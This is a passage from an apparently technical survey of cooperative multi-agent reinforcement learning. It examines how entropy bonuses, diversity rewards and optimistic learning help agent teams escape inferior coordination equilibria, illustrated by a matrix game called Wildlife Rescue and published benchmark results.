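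Two of the paper's other experiments separate the causes better. On a simulated four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues replaced HASAC's random policies with deterministic ones plus a fixed amount of noise. This version earned less and varied more between runs, so learning when to be random helped more than adding noise everywhere. They also compared HASAC with MASAC on nine tasks in which two robot hands handle objects, with the same settings for both. HASAC scored higher on all nine:

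| Task | HASAC | MASAC |
|---|---|---|
| Catching an object with the hands side by side | 45.9 | 36.4 |
| Opening a door inwards | 475.6 | 428.8 |
| Opening a door outwards | 542.1 | 528.1 |
| Closing a door inwards | 429.8 | 425.9 |

The gain was 26% on the first task and about 1% on the last, and on several tasks the spread between runs was larger than the gap between the two methods. Updating in sequence usually helps, but both methods used the same entropy bonus, and these tasks have no known inferior equilibrium to escape.

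### Can a method provably avoid relative overgeneralisation?

Sheng and colleagues claim that Stein Variational Negotiated Reasoning (SVNR) is the first method with such a proof. They distinguish two kinds of relative overgeneralisation. Perceived relative overgeneralisation happens during training, when an agent learns the wrong joint policy because it misjudges its partners, as in MADDPG, which takes the partners' actions from old data. Executed relative overgeneralisation happens during play, when agents know the right joint policy but lose reward because they don't know what the others are doing, as in MASQL, where agents sample their actions separately.

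To avoid both, SVNR makes the agents negotiate. They start with a set of randomly chosen joint actions and repeatedly adjust them. Agent 1 adjusts its part alone, and each later agent adjusts its part given the parts of all earlier agents. Each adjustment moves the set closer to the joint softmax. Because every joint distribution is a product of such conditional distributions, the chain can represent any correlation between agents, including "play A if your partner does".

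The proof needs several conditions:

- The negotiation must have this nested structure and run until it converges.
- The critic must learn the values of joint actions exactly.
- The temperature must fall to zero, which leaves only the best joint actions.
- During play, each agent must take its part from the same negotiated joint action.

This result is expected under these conditions, because the team effectively becomes a single controller, which has no coordination problem. However, the conditions are hard to meet. The proof does not cover the practical version, which replaces the negotiation with neural networks. Each agent's network also takes random numbers from the agents earlier in the chain, so the agents must exchange these numbers or agree on them in advance, which centralised training with decentralised execution does not usually allow.

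Sheng and colleagues tested SVNR on a three-agent version of the two-hill game, called Max of Three, and made it harder by shrinking the better hill. The better hill was worth up to 10 and the other up to 0. In a second task, Particle Gather, four agents steered two particles, with one agent for each particle's horizontal movement and one for its vertical movement. They earned 5 if both particles reached a landmark together and lost 2 if only one did. Average test rewards were:

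| Task | SVNR | MASQL | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max of Three, widest hill | 9.60 | 8.92 | 2.08 |
| Max of Three, medium hill | 9.64 | −0.58 | −0.66 |
| Max of Three, narrowest hill | 9.71 | −0.34 | −0.64 |
| Particle Gather | 4.76 | −0.54 | 0.00 |

MADDPG scored zero in Particle Gather because its particles learned to stay away from the landmark, the equivalent of playing safe. MASQL succeeded on the widest hill and failed on the others.

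In most scenarios, Sheng and colleagues gave every method the same temperature schedule, which started above 500 and then decayed. All of the methods therefore explored widely at first, but most still settled on the worse hill. SVNR also failed on the narrowest hill when the researchers removed each agent's information about the others. These results suggest that linking the agents' choices mattered more than the amount of randomness.

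The experiments do not quite match the theory, since the schedule decays to a tuned starting value between 0.1 and 10, while the proof requires zero. The tasks have at most four agents, and Sheng and colleagues name scaling as the main limitation because at least one agent must reason about all the others.

### Adaptive temperatures

A fixed temperature gives agents too much randomness at one stage of training or too little at another. HASAC can adjust its temperature automatically, raising it when a policy's entropy falls below a target and lowering it when entropy is above the target. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2020) take another approach with LICA, which they present in *Learning Implicit Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that an ordinary entropy bonus strongly pushes up the probability of rare actions but only weakly pushes down that of a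 favourite action, so agents stick to a few favourites.

LICA divides the push by the policy's current entropy:

slope for action a = −ξ (log p(a) + 1) / H(p)

Here ξ is a constant that sets the strength. An agent that picks B 90% of the time and the other two actions 5% each has an entropy of 0.39 nats, so the push is 2.8 times as strong as for a uniform policy. At 99% B, it is about 17 times as strong. This is the same as rewarding the logarithm of entropy. That reward goes to negative infinity as a policy becomes deterministic, so no agent can commit completely to one action.

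Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus on a StarCraft map where five marines fight six. With ordinary bonus weights of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.17, small changes in the weight sometimes produced very different levels of randomness in the policy. With LICA's adaptive rule, raising ξ from 0.06 to 0.11 had a predictable effect and stopped the policy from settling too early. With the best ordinary bonus, the team reached a similar win rate, but more slowly and in a sudden jump rather than steadily. The adaptive rule made exploration easier to tune, at least on this map.

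LICA's entropy bonus would not by itself solve Wildlife Rescue, because it changes how much the agents explore but not which actions they explore together. A team close to (B,B) gets a strong push towards randomness, but the way to be random that loses the least reward is still to play C.

ADER (Kim and Sung, 2023) gives each agent its own temperature so that agents can explore by different amounts. It learns these temperatures by splitting the team's value as QMIX does. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ADER as the closest earlier work to its own method but identifies three limits. ADER adjusts the randomness of policies rather than the rewards for exploring, it has no explicit criterion for the best division of exploration between agents, and it is incompatible with MAPPO and independent PPO because it needs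 a QMIX-style split.

Separate entropy temperatures for each agent make sense when one agent can discover an improvement while its partners behave predictably. At (B,B), neither agent can do so alone, because both have to try A at the same time, and dividing exploration between them does not make that happen.

### Does strong entropy remove the bad equilibrium?

If the temperature is high enough, the objective has only one peak, so learning cannot get stuck at a lower one. Zhang and colleagues, whose two-action game showed how policy gradients reach a worse corner, use this fact to prove global convergence for a network of agents that each see only their neighbourhood. In their argument, the expected reward can curve upwards when two agents change together, which creates separate peaks. Entropy always curves downwards, so a strong enough entropy term outweighs the upward curvature everywhere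 and leaves a single peak.

In the two-action game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, the reward's upward curvature is at most 3 and the entropy's downward curvature is at least 4τ. Any temperature above 0.75 therefore leaves only one peak, and a pair that starts near the worse corner moves away from that corner. At a temperature of 0.75, each agent chooses the better action about 91% of the time at this peak, for an average reward of about 1.66.

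The general theorem has demanding conditions:

- Every action must keep at least some minimum probability throughout training.
- An agent's influence on others must fade quickly with distance in the network.
- The temperature must exceed a bound on the reward's curvature divided by the smallest weight that any local state has in the entropy term.

Each agent's weights sum to 1, so an agent with 100 local states has a smallest weight of at most 0.01. The temperature must then exceed 100 times the curvature bound, which can make the entropy bonus far outweigh the task reward.

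The proof also guarantees convergence to the best policy under the regularised objective, not under the original reward. The distance to that policy shrinks geometrically, down to a floor set by sampling error, the critic's approximation error and each agent's limited view. Zhang and colleagues call strong entropy a remedy rather than a universal fix. Their main experiment varies the observation range of each agent's critic, so it does not test whether entropy helps a team escape a poor equilibrium.

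In Wildlife Rescue, an entropy bonus with a temperature of 10 removes the better equilibrium along with the trap, because the regularised optimum is the wrong behaviour. From every starting point above, the turn-taking agents end up playing A 10% of the time, B 40% and C 50%. If each then always plays its most likely action, they get (C,C), which is worth 5 and is not an equilibrium.

*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that, with enough entropy, policy gradients reach the same joint policy from any starting point. Agents from separate training runs can then play together as well as they play with their own partners. Independent PPO agents almost achieved this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Overcooked, a cooking game. But in a third environment, based on the card game Yokai, the entropy needed to make all runs agree led to extremely poor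 policies, even after the agents stopped acting randomly. The paper also proves that, in a toy game, the policy all runs reach is worse than other policies with the same symmetry.

The temperature can also change which equilibria exist. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) proves that a smooth form of Q-learning with an exploration parameter converges to quantal response equilibria in a class of games that includes common-reward games. As the parameter changes, equilibria can appear, vanish or lose their stability at a critical value. The paper also proves that tuning the parameter can move the agents to a much better equilibrium or a much worse one, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. A team at (A,A) in Wildlife Rescue reaches such a critical value at a temperature between 5 and 10.

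### Selecting one convention among language-model agents

A single stable convention can be valuable even if it isn't the best one. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to groups of language-model agents. One agent may expect to divide the work while another expects to debate each answer. Both conventions are reasonable, but mixing them produces incoherent behaviour. Xie and colleagues prove that persistently choosing the wrong convention, or drifting between conventions, can cause a loss that grows linearly with the number of episodes.

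DICE gives each agent a temperature that can vary by state. If the combined curvature of the entropy terms exceeds the strength with which agents' choices affect one another, the game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium, and the paper's updates converge to it. Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of condition, but DICE uses entropy mainly to settle which convention the agents use, with exploration secondary.

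DICE has two versions. DICE-PC learns which of a limited set of prompting actions each agent should take and leaves the language models unchanged. DICE-FT adjusts a small part of the models' parameters. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC scored an average of 4.3 percentage points higher than other methods that control prompts, and DICE-FT scored an average of 8.5 points higher than other fine-tuning methods.

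These gains show that choosing a convention explicitly can help, but not that the chosen convention is the best. The uniqueness theorem rules out rival equilibria without comparing their rewards, and in Wildlife Rescue the only equilibrium at a high temperature is a poor one. Xie and colleagues say the uniqueness condition can be too conservative for large language models, so they use it to guide design and to look for warning signs during training.

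### When randomness favours the better action

The three matrix games in this section suggest checking which action does best against a partner that plays uniformly, because an entropy bonus pulls every policy towards uniform play.

| Game | Average for the best joint action's part | Highest average among other actions | Where strong entropy leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' two-action game | 1.0 | 0.5 | The better equilibrium |
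| Liu and colleagues' game, with a mismatch penalty of 20 | −6.7 | −10 | The best equilibrium |
| Wildlife Rescue | −6.3 | 3.7 | Mostly C and B |

In the first two games, randomness alone can move a team out of a poor convention. In Wildlife Rescue, however, each agent has a reason to avoid A because the other's actions are noisy.

*MAPPO-LCR* (2025) tested entropy weights from 0 to 0.5 in a public goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a common pool that is multiplied by a factor r. When r was below 5, cooperation emerged only with an entropy weight above 0.01, because the agents tried cooperating more often early in training and the central critic learned from those attempts. When r was above 5, the same randomness kept the players from settling on full cooperation. The players had individual rewards, so this is only an analogy for a team with a shared reward, but it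 shows that an entropy bonus can help agents leave one equilibrium and make it harder for them to stay in another.

Early randomness is most useful when agents can act on what it reveals. Two agents that play uniformly try (A,A) in one play out of nine, so a central critic soon learns that it is worth 11. Independent softmax policies lose this information by averaging the 11 with the −30. Agents that sample from the joint softmax, or choose in sequence with each conditioning on the earlier choices, can use it while the temperature is still high. As the temperature falls, these agents concentrate on (A,A), while independent agents that began at random concentrate on (B,B).

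## Can a diversity bonus move a team out of a poor equilibrium?

In Wildlife Rescue, a bonus for acting differently from one's partner moves a team from (B,B) to (B,C), which earns less. A bonus for having several distinguishable joint behaviours can take the team to (A,A), if all the agents follow one shared signal and (A,A) is among the behaviours they try. Researchers call both aims diversity. The first bonus rewards agent-level diversity, a difference between agents, as when one defends and another attacks. The second rewards team-level diversity, a difference between whole joint behaviours, as when a team can play either an attacking or a defensive game.

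### Paying agents to act differently

Suppose the team earns an extra d points whenever its two agents choose different animals. The matching pairs keep their rewards of 11, 7 and 5, while the reward for (B,C) rises to 6 + d. This is higher than the reward for (B,B) once d exceeds 1, and higher than the reward for the optimum, (A,A), once d exceeds 5.

| Bonus d | Highest-scoring joint action | Equilibria |
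|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (A,A) | (A,A), (B,B) |
| 1 to 5 | (A,A) | (A,A), (B,C), (C,B) |
| 5 to 11 | (B,C) or (C,B) | (A,A), (B,C), (C,B) |
| Above 11 | (B,C) or (C,B) | (B,C), (C,B) |

A bonus of 3 breaks up (B,B). One agent switches to C, which raises the score from 7 to 9, of which 6 is task reward, and the team stays at (B,C). No bonus of this kind takes the team from (B,B) to (A,A), because an agent that leaves B for A earns the same bonus as one that leaves for C, but 36 points less task reward. If the researchers later switch the bonus off, the agent at C gains a point by going back to B, so the team returns to (B,B).

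The bonus also changes how often an agent's partner must try A before A becomes the agent's best reply. Going from no bonus to d = 3 lowers this threshold from 31% to 20% for the agent whose partner plays C, but raises it from 77% to 82% for the agent whose partner plays B.

### MAVEN: one signal, several joint behaviours

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, proposed Multi-Agent Variational Exploration, which adds team-level diversity to QMIX. Training works as follows:

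1. At the start of an episode, a small network called the hierarchical policy looks at the initial state and draws a latent variable z, for example a number from 1 to 16. Every agent receives the same z.
2. Each agent's action values depend on z as well as on its own observations, and the agents keep the same z for the whole episode.
3. Q-learning updates the values that belong to that z.
4. Another network, q, tries to guess z from the joint trajectory. The agents' networks change so that the guess becomes easier.
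5. The hierarchical policy learns from the team's return, so it comes to favour the values of z that pay best.

The fourth step raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the joint trajectory τ and z:

I(τ; z) ≥ H(z) + E[log q(z | τ)]

Without it, every value of z could lead to the same joint behaviour.

The shared signal lets agents change actions together, which avoids the penalty for changing alone. Suppose a team at (B,B) plays (A,A) whenever z = 1, which happens in a tenth of episodes. Its average reward is 7.4, and training should soon favor a hierarchical policy that draws z = 1 more often. Agents that try A independently mostly produce mismatches, each with a reward of −30.

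Like PMIC's measure of coordination, however, mutual information takes no account of reward, so it does not steer any value of z towards (A,A). If three values of z led to distinct joint actions drawn at random from the nine in the matrix, there would be a one-in-three chance that one of them was (A,A). In larger teams, 16 values of z would cover very few of the possible joint actions. The Q-learning step also pulls every value of z towards joint actions that the team already rates highly, and a team at (B,B) has seldom seen (A,A) succeed.

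Mahajan and colleagues tested MAVEN on a ten-step matrix game. A team must take one joint action and switch to another at the end to earn the maximum return of 13. The payoffs in the first state are not monotonic, which makes it harder for QMIX to change course. Over 20 random initialisations, the median QMIX team stuck at a return of 10, while the median MAVEN team reached 13. This is good evidence that committed, coordinated exploration can avoid an inferior joint policy. The teams learned from scratch, so the result does not show that a team can leave such a policy once it has settled on it.

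A StarCraft map with two corridors comes closer to that. Two marines could reach an enemy through a short corridor or a long one, and the researchers closed the short one after 5 million training steps. MAVEN switched to the long corridor quickly, while QMIX never recovered. But closing the short corridor made the old convention worthless, so the team lost nothing by abandoning it, whereas a team at (B,B) still receives a reward of 7 from its old convention.

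On another map, with 16 values of z, performance fell when a uniform distribution replaced MAVEN's learned choice of z, and fell further without the mutual-information term.

The evidence from standard StarCraft maps is less consistent. Mahajan and colleagues report large gains for MAVEN over QMIX on two of the hardest maps. According to the NeurIPS (2019) summary of the reviews, the original submission was considerably better than QMIX in only one case, and much better results arrived during the review. Later comparisons conflict. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Toward Efficient Multi-Agent Exploration with Trajectory Entropy Maximization*, found MAVEN worse than QMIX on the corridor map (0.36 against 0.57) and better on 6h_vs_8z (0.42 against 0.23). Zhou, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *AIR*, found that MAVEN worked on corridor and failed completely on 6h_vs_8z. The two studies used different versions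 of StarCraft, which may explain part of the conflict.

### Does the team need the signal after training?

MAVEN also draws z at the start of every test episode, so all the agents must know its value. *AgentMixer* (2024) argues that most methods with correlated policies violate decentralised execution for this kind of reason, and cites wireless devices as a case where agents must act autonomously. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) adds that agents who sample independently cannot reproduce correlated behaviour even when they learn from a perfect teacher. A shared random seed closes much of this gap, but it requires a public channel, which some deployments do not allow.

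The objection applies to the matrix. A team that uses a shared z to play (A,A) and (B,B) equally often averages 9. If each agent instead draws its own z, the agents mismatch half the time and the average falls to −10.5.

One solution is to share the randomness in advance. In the protocol of *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023), all players see a sequence of random bits before play starts and use it to pick the same joint policy later, without communicating during the game. Agents that share a reward have a simpler option, which is to fix z. The return from alternating between joint behaviours is the average of their separate returns, so the best single behaviour does at least as well. For example, a team that has learned to play (A,A) when z = 1 can keep z at 1. VM3-AC's results support this, since its performance barely dropped when zeros replaced its shared random vector after training.

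Neither answer fully covers MAVEN, because its choice of z depends on the initial global state. If the best joint behaviour varies with the starting position and no agent sees all of that position, the agents still need a message at the start of the episode, since random bits shared beforehand contain no information about the starting position.

### Rewards for being recognisable

Agent-level methods usually start from a different difficulty. To save computation, many teams share one policy network, and agents with the same network tend to act alike when they see similar things. Identity-based methods such as EOI and CDS (both from 2021) counter this by rewarding mutual information between an agent's trajectory and its identity. They train a classifier q to guess which agent produced a trajectory, and agent i receives

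r(τ, i) = log q(i | τ) + log n,

where n is the number of agents. A trajectory that the classifier attributes to the right agent with certainty earns log n, or 0.69 for two agents. A trajectory that either agent could equally have produced earns 0.

In the matrix, with a classifier that sees only actions, the agents earn no bonus at (A,A) or (B,B), and each earns 0.69 at (B,C). A weight above about 1.44 on this bonus is enough to move one agent from B to C. This bonus is a learned version of d and gives the same result.

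Li and Zhu identify a further weakness. Once the classifier is accurate, an agent earns the full log n by repeating a trajectory that is already recognisably its own. For a trajectory that nobody has tried, they set q to zero, which makes the reward minus infinity, but this depends on an extra class that they add to the classifier for unseen trajectories. An ordinary classifier's probabilities for the n agents sum to 1, so an undecided one would give a new trajectory a reward of about 0. That is still less than log n, so Li and Zhu are right that exploring reduces the bonus of an agent that has settled into a recognisable habit.

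### TEE: distance in place of identity

Trajectory Entropy Exploration (TEE), Li and Zhu's alternative, rewards agents for having trajectories that lie far apart. A network first turns each agent's history into a vector. It learns to keep each agent's vectors near a learnable marker for that agent and away from the other agents' markers. The agent's bonus then depends on the distances D₁ to D_k between its vector and its k nearest neighbours among the team:

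r = log(1 + (1/k) Σⱼ Dⱼⁿ)

With two agents, the bonus is 0 at a distance of 0, 0.69 at a distance of 1 and 2.30 at a distance of 3. Unlike the identity bonus, it is not capped at log n, so agents that are already recognisable still gain by moving further apart. It resembles a novelty bonus, except that it compares an agent with its teammates instead of with the team's past. Because QMIX trains all agents on one shared reward, TEE gives each agent an extra network that learns from that agent's bonus.

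Li and Zhu tested TEE on Pac-Men, a maze where four agents collect dots from four rooms, and on StarCraft and football. Each result below is an average over five seeds, after 5 million steps:

| Task | QMIX | MAPPO | MAVEN | EOI | PMIC | TEE with QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Men | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
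| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Raising QMIX's exploration rate from 0.05 to 0.12 lifted its score on corridor from 0.57 to 0.65, which did not close the gap with TEE. TEE also kept its lead as teams grew. In battles with 5, 10, 15 and 20 agents a side, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.89, while QMIX's fell from 0.68 to 0.11.

The margins are large, but they need some caution. Li and Zhu gave all the methods the same settings, which may disadvantage PMIC because its weights need tuning for each task. Their paper also reports two different scores for QMIX on the same ten-against-eleven battle, 0.57 in one table and 0.43 in another. *Self-Supervised Multi-Agent Diversity with Nonparametric Entropy Maximization* (Li and Zhu, 2025) and *Learning Distinguishable Trajectory Representation with Contrastive Loss* (Li, Zhu and colleagues) make the same case for a closely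 related method, so three of the papers that criticise identity-based rewards come from one group.

A distance bonus could prevent agents from learning tasks that require them to act alike. Li and Zhu tested this on four StarCraft battles in which agents do best by all firing at the same enemy, and TEE beat QMIX on each. The bonus has a weight of only 0.02 to 0.05 in these experiments, so the task reward can override it. In Wildlife Rescue, the bonus shrinks as the agents converge, whether on the tiger or the deer.

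### AIR: switching between two kinds of exploration

AIR (Adaptive exploration via Identity Recognition) uses the same kind of classifier but can reverse its effect. Agent k picks the action u that maximises

Q_k(τ, u) − α log q(k | τ, u)

When α is positive, the agent favours actions that the classifier would not attribute to it, so it departs from its habits. Zhou, Zhang and Fan call this individual exploration. When α is negative, the agent favours actions that the classifier can attribute to it, which makes the agents differ from one another. This is collective exploration. The method adjusts α during training by comparing the classifier's current uncertainty with its running average.

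On the corridor map, α was positive for roughly the first 2 million steps and peaked at about 1.5 million, when the agents visited a much wider region than before. It then turned negative, and by 3.5 million steps the agents' trajectories had become easy to tell apart. Versions of AIR that could use only positive or only negative values of α did much worse than the full method on two hard maps. The full method had the highest win rate on five of six StarCraft maps and was clearly ahead on two harder football scenarios.

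The rule has little effect at (B,B). The exact probability that an action came from agent k is the agent's own probability of choosing it, divided by the sum of all the agents' probabilities. If two agents both play B 90% of the time, C 8% and A 2%, this ratio is one half for every action, so the extra term adds the same amount to A, B and C and changes nothing. Once the agents differ, each still picks its action separately, so an agent that switches from B to A alone is penalized as much as before.

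### CoDiCon: ranking teammates against each other

Mai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity*, add competition to a cooperative team. Their method, CoDiCon, gives agent i the reward

r_i = r_team + λ r_i^rank,

where a ranking network produces the second term and λ sets its weight. The network first learns to give the agents clearly different rewards, close to a fixed ordered sequence that is mostly negative. It then changes in whatever direction makes policies trained on the combined reward earn more of the team reward.

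That last adjustment is meant to stop competition from harming the team, but it defines improvement by the ordinary policy gradient of the team reward. At (B,B) this gradient points away from A, which is the original trap, so CoDiCon would tend to learn rankings that discourage A. Only the arbitrary rewards from the early stage could push an agent toward A, and they would have to push both agents at once.

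Mai and colleagues tested CoDiCon on their own version of Pac-Men, in which spreading out is the inferior outcome. Four agents start near four rooms, and the lower room holds the most dots. An episode lasts 17 steps, too few for one agent to clear that room, so the best plan is for two agents to go there and leave another room empty. EOI's agents spread out to all four rooms, but CoDiCon's agents found the better plan. A method that gives teammates different rewards therefore doesn't have to make them behave differently.

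CoDiCon also beat MAPPO, EOI and CDS on most of six StarCraft maps and on three football scenarios, with a wider margin on the harder scenarios. EOI and CDS were highly unstable on two of the StarCraft maps, which gives some outside support to Li and Zhu's criticism of identity-based rewards.

### Dividing roles is usually a different problem

In both versions of Pac-Men, one agent can improve the result by changing its behavior alone, so neither team is at a sub-optimal coordination equilibrium. In Mai and colleagues' version, a single agent that leaves its own room for the lower one completes the best plan. In Li and Zhu's version, QMIX's agents crowd into the bottom room and compete for the same dots, so an agent that left for an empty room would probably raise the team's total. The agents don't leave because the other rooms are 6 or 10 steps away, outside their view. Agent-level diversity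 suits both cases well because each team has failed to discover an improvement that one agent could make.

StarCraft and football are harder to classify because nobody has a payoff table for them. Li and Zhu show one agent luring most of the enemies away while its teammates surround the rest. This is a clear division of roles, but it does not show that the team was previously in an equilibrium, where no single agent could do better by changing its own behaviour. The strongest results for TEE, AIR and CoDiCon are therefore evidence about exploration and specialisation, but only weak evidence about escape from a poor equilibrium.

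### When does a task reward diversity at all?

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, study teams whose agents divide a fixed budget of effort among several tasks. An inner function T turns the agents' efforts on one task into a score for that task, and an outer function U combines the scores into the team's reward. They define the heterogeneity gain as

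ΔR = R_het − R_hom,

the best reward available when agents may divide their effort differently, minus the best available when all must divide it in the same way.

Whether diversity brings a gain depends on the curvature of T and U. A function is Schur-convex if it rises when the same total is spread less evenly, and Schur-concave if it rises when the total is spread more evenly. Amir and colleagues prove that there is no gain when T is Schur-concave. When T is strictly Schur-convex and U rises with every score, there is a gain unless every optimal plan in which all agents act identically puts all their effort into one task. There is also no gain if U is strictly Schur-convex and the task scores always add up to the same total.

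Take two agents and two tasks. Let each task's score be the largest effort that any agent gives it, and let the team's reward be the lower of the two scores. Identical agents do best by splitting their effort evenly, for a reward of 1/2. Specialists cover one task each, for a reward of 1. With four agents and four tasks, the gains are:

| Outer function U | Inner function T | Gain if agents can split effort | Gain if each picks one task |
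|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Maximum | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mean | Maximum | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | Mean | 0 | 0.25 |
| Any other pairing of minimum, mean and maximum | | 0 | 0 |

Agents that learned these games by trial and error reproduced the predicted gains. The predicted signs of the gains also held in a simulated navigation task, a game of tag and a football drill. Amir and colleagues then built HetGPS, an algorithm that adjusts a task's reward function to widen the gap between teams with separate networks and teams with a shared one. It found the combination for which the theory predicts a gain, a convex inner function and a concave outer one. The gain disappeared when agents with a shared network could sense each other, because they then behaved differently without separate networks.

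The heterogeneity gain compares the best outcomes available, so it does not predict which outcome learners will reach. In Wildlife Rescue the gain is zero, since identical agents can play (A,A). In the two-task example with one task per agent, the gain is 1, but there is no trap, because if both agents pick the same task and earn 0, either can raise this to 1 by switching tasks.

A game can also reward diversity and still leave its agents unable to reach the diverse optimum one change at a time. Reversing the order of agent 1's actions in Wildlife Rescue, as some benchmarks do with the climbing game, moves the 11 to (C,A) and leaves the 7 at (B,B). Identical agents now earn at most 7, so diversity is worth 4 points. The bonus d makes (C,A) more attractive but still fails, because an agent that deviates from (B,B) on its own does best by moving to the cell worth 6, as before.

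### Choosing how much diversity

Since the right amount of diversity varies with the task, some methods control it directly. DiCo (Diversity Control), which Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok introduced in 2024, pays no bonus. It builds a chosen amount of difference into the policies. Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give its rule for agent i with observation o:

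π_i(o) = π_shared(o) + (θ / S) · π_own,i(o)

DiCo gives each agent a policy with two parts, one common to all the agents and one belonging to that agent. It multiplies the agents' own parts by θ/S, where θ is the target diversity and S is the current diversity of those parts, measured as the average distance between the action distributions of every pair of agents. If S is 0.5 and θ is 1, DiCo doubles the agents' own parts.

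Someone still has to choose θ. Patel and Jerath's method, ADiCo (Adaptive Diversity Control), finds it during training by repeating four steps:

1. Shift the target slightly up or down, following a sine wave.
2. Train the agents at that target.
3. Measure the average return over 200 test episodes.
4. Move the underlying target in the direction that went with higher returns.

They tested it with three agents on two simulated tasks, each in three configurations, with five seeds. In Navigation the agents travel to goals, and in Balance they carry an object on a platform they hold up together.

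| Configuration | Diversity that ADiCo settled at |
|---|---|
| Navigation, one goal | Near 0 |
| Navigation, two goals | About 0.8 |
| Navigation, three goals | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Balance, object of mass 2, 3 or 4 | Low in all three |

ADiCo earned rewards comparable to DiCo's with the best of nine fixed diversity targets. Trying all nine takes 108 million frames for each configuration, compared with 12 million for one ADiCo run. When Patel and Jerath left diversity uncontrolled in Balance, it rose as the reward declined, and performance collapsed with the heaviest object. On Navigation with three goals, ADiCo reached about the same diversity whether its target started at 0, 0.5 or 1.

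These experiments show that feedback can find a suitable degree of specialisation, but they do not test escape from a poor convention. Patel and Jerath acknowledge that ADiCo may itself settle at a local optimum, because it follows small changes in return. ADiCo also controls only a single number, diversity, which is zero for (A,A), (B,B) and (C,C) alike in Wildlife Rescue, so no diversity target can separate the tiger from the deer.

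A diversity target of zero would help only if it made the agents choose the same action, not just follow the same policy. The team would then pick among rewards of 11, 7 and 5, and both agents would switch from B to A together. If the agents share a policy but sample their actions separately, a gradual shift from B to A still produces mismatches worth −30.

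## Can learners escape without extra buffers or bonuses?

In Wildlife Rescue, two learners can find (A,A) with no stored trajectories and no bonus if each judges an action by its best possible reward instead of its average reward. The best reward is 11 for A, 7 for B and 6 for C, so both agents choose A. This is called optimistic learning. Other approaches change the task, the order in which agents decide, or the way the team estimates joint values.

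### Judging an action by its best outcome

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) traces optimistic learning to distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000. Each agent keeps a value for each of its own actions and changes it only when the new estimate is higher. Suppose a pair has settled at (B,B) and each agent explores uniformly 10% of the time. When one agent tries A alone, the team's reward drops by 37 points, but the agents' values don't change. About once in 900 plays, both try A together. Both then raise A's value to 11 and switch to it at the same time, which ordinary learners fail to do.

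Optimism does not help a team choose between equally good optima, because the actions that lead to them all have the same best outcome.

The more serious weakness appears when rewards are random. Suppose that (C,C) gives a reward of 20 half the time and −10 otherwise. Its average is still 5, but C's best outcome is now 20, so both agents choose C. A learner cannot tell from the reward alone whether a bad result came from its partner's mistake or from chance, so if it ignores bad results caused by mistakes, it also ignores those caused by chance.

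Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat introduced in 2007, is a compromise. Values fall as well as rise, but they fall more slowly. The ratio of the two learning rates sets the degree of optimism. Against a partner that plays at random, the values in Wildlife Rescue settle around these levels:

| Downward rate ÷ upward rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary learning) | −6.3 | −5.7 | 3.7 |
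| 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 0 (distributed Q-learning) | 11 | 7 | 6 |

A ranks first when the ratio is below 1/7. But if the partner has already settled on B and explores 10% of the time, the ratio must be below about 0.004. So moderate optimism can keep a team from drifting to (B,B), but it rarely brings back a team that is already there. Lucky rewards can also mislead it. At a ratio of 0.1, a pair that always plays the noisy (C,C) values it at about 17, more than the tiger.

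In lenient learning, from Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2006) and later Wei and Luke, agents start out optimistic, ignoring most bad results, and gradually become ordinary average-reward learners. This suits Wildlife Rescue, because once both agents play A almost every time, A's average is close to 11 and no optimism is needed. The later averaging also corrects inflated values, though a team drawn to (C,C) by luck would then move to B, not A.

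All three methods need only an agent's own actions and the shared reward, but they work best when every agent can see the full state. With neural networks, the value estimates contain random errors, and a learner that favours upward changes accumulates the errors that are too high. Zhao and colleagues tested a hysteretic deep Q-network in the cooking game Overcooked, and the most optimistic setting produced the highest value estimates and the worst performance.

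### Clipping the advantage

Zhao and colleagues applied optimism to policies instead of values. Their method, OptiMAPPO, changes one line of MAPPO. For each action taken, MAPPO computes an advantage, which is how much better the result was than the critic predicted. It then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. OptiMAPPO sets the negative advantages to zero. A more general version multiplies them by a number η between 0 and 1, and is the same as MAPPO when η = 1.

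In Wildlife Rescue, clipping closes most of the gap between A and the other actions, but A still ranks last. When both agents play at random, the average reward is −2.8, and the expected advantages are −3.6 for A, −2.9 for B and 6.4 for C. After clipping, they are 5.5, 6.2 and 6.4. A remains last because the clipped advantages are averaged over the other agent's actions, so an action with several fairly good outcomes can score higher than one with a single excellent outcome.

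Clipping also does little to help a team that has already settled on (B,B). If each agent there plays A 1% of the time, the failed attempts lower the team's average reward to about 6.3. An ordinary (B,B) result is then better than average, so the expected clipped advantage is 0.72 for B and 0.05 for A.

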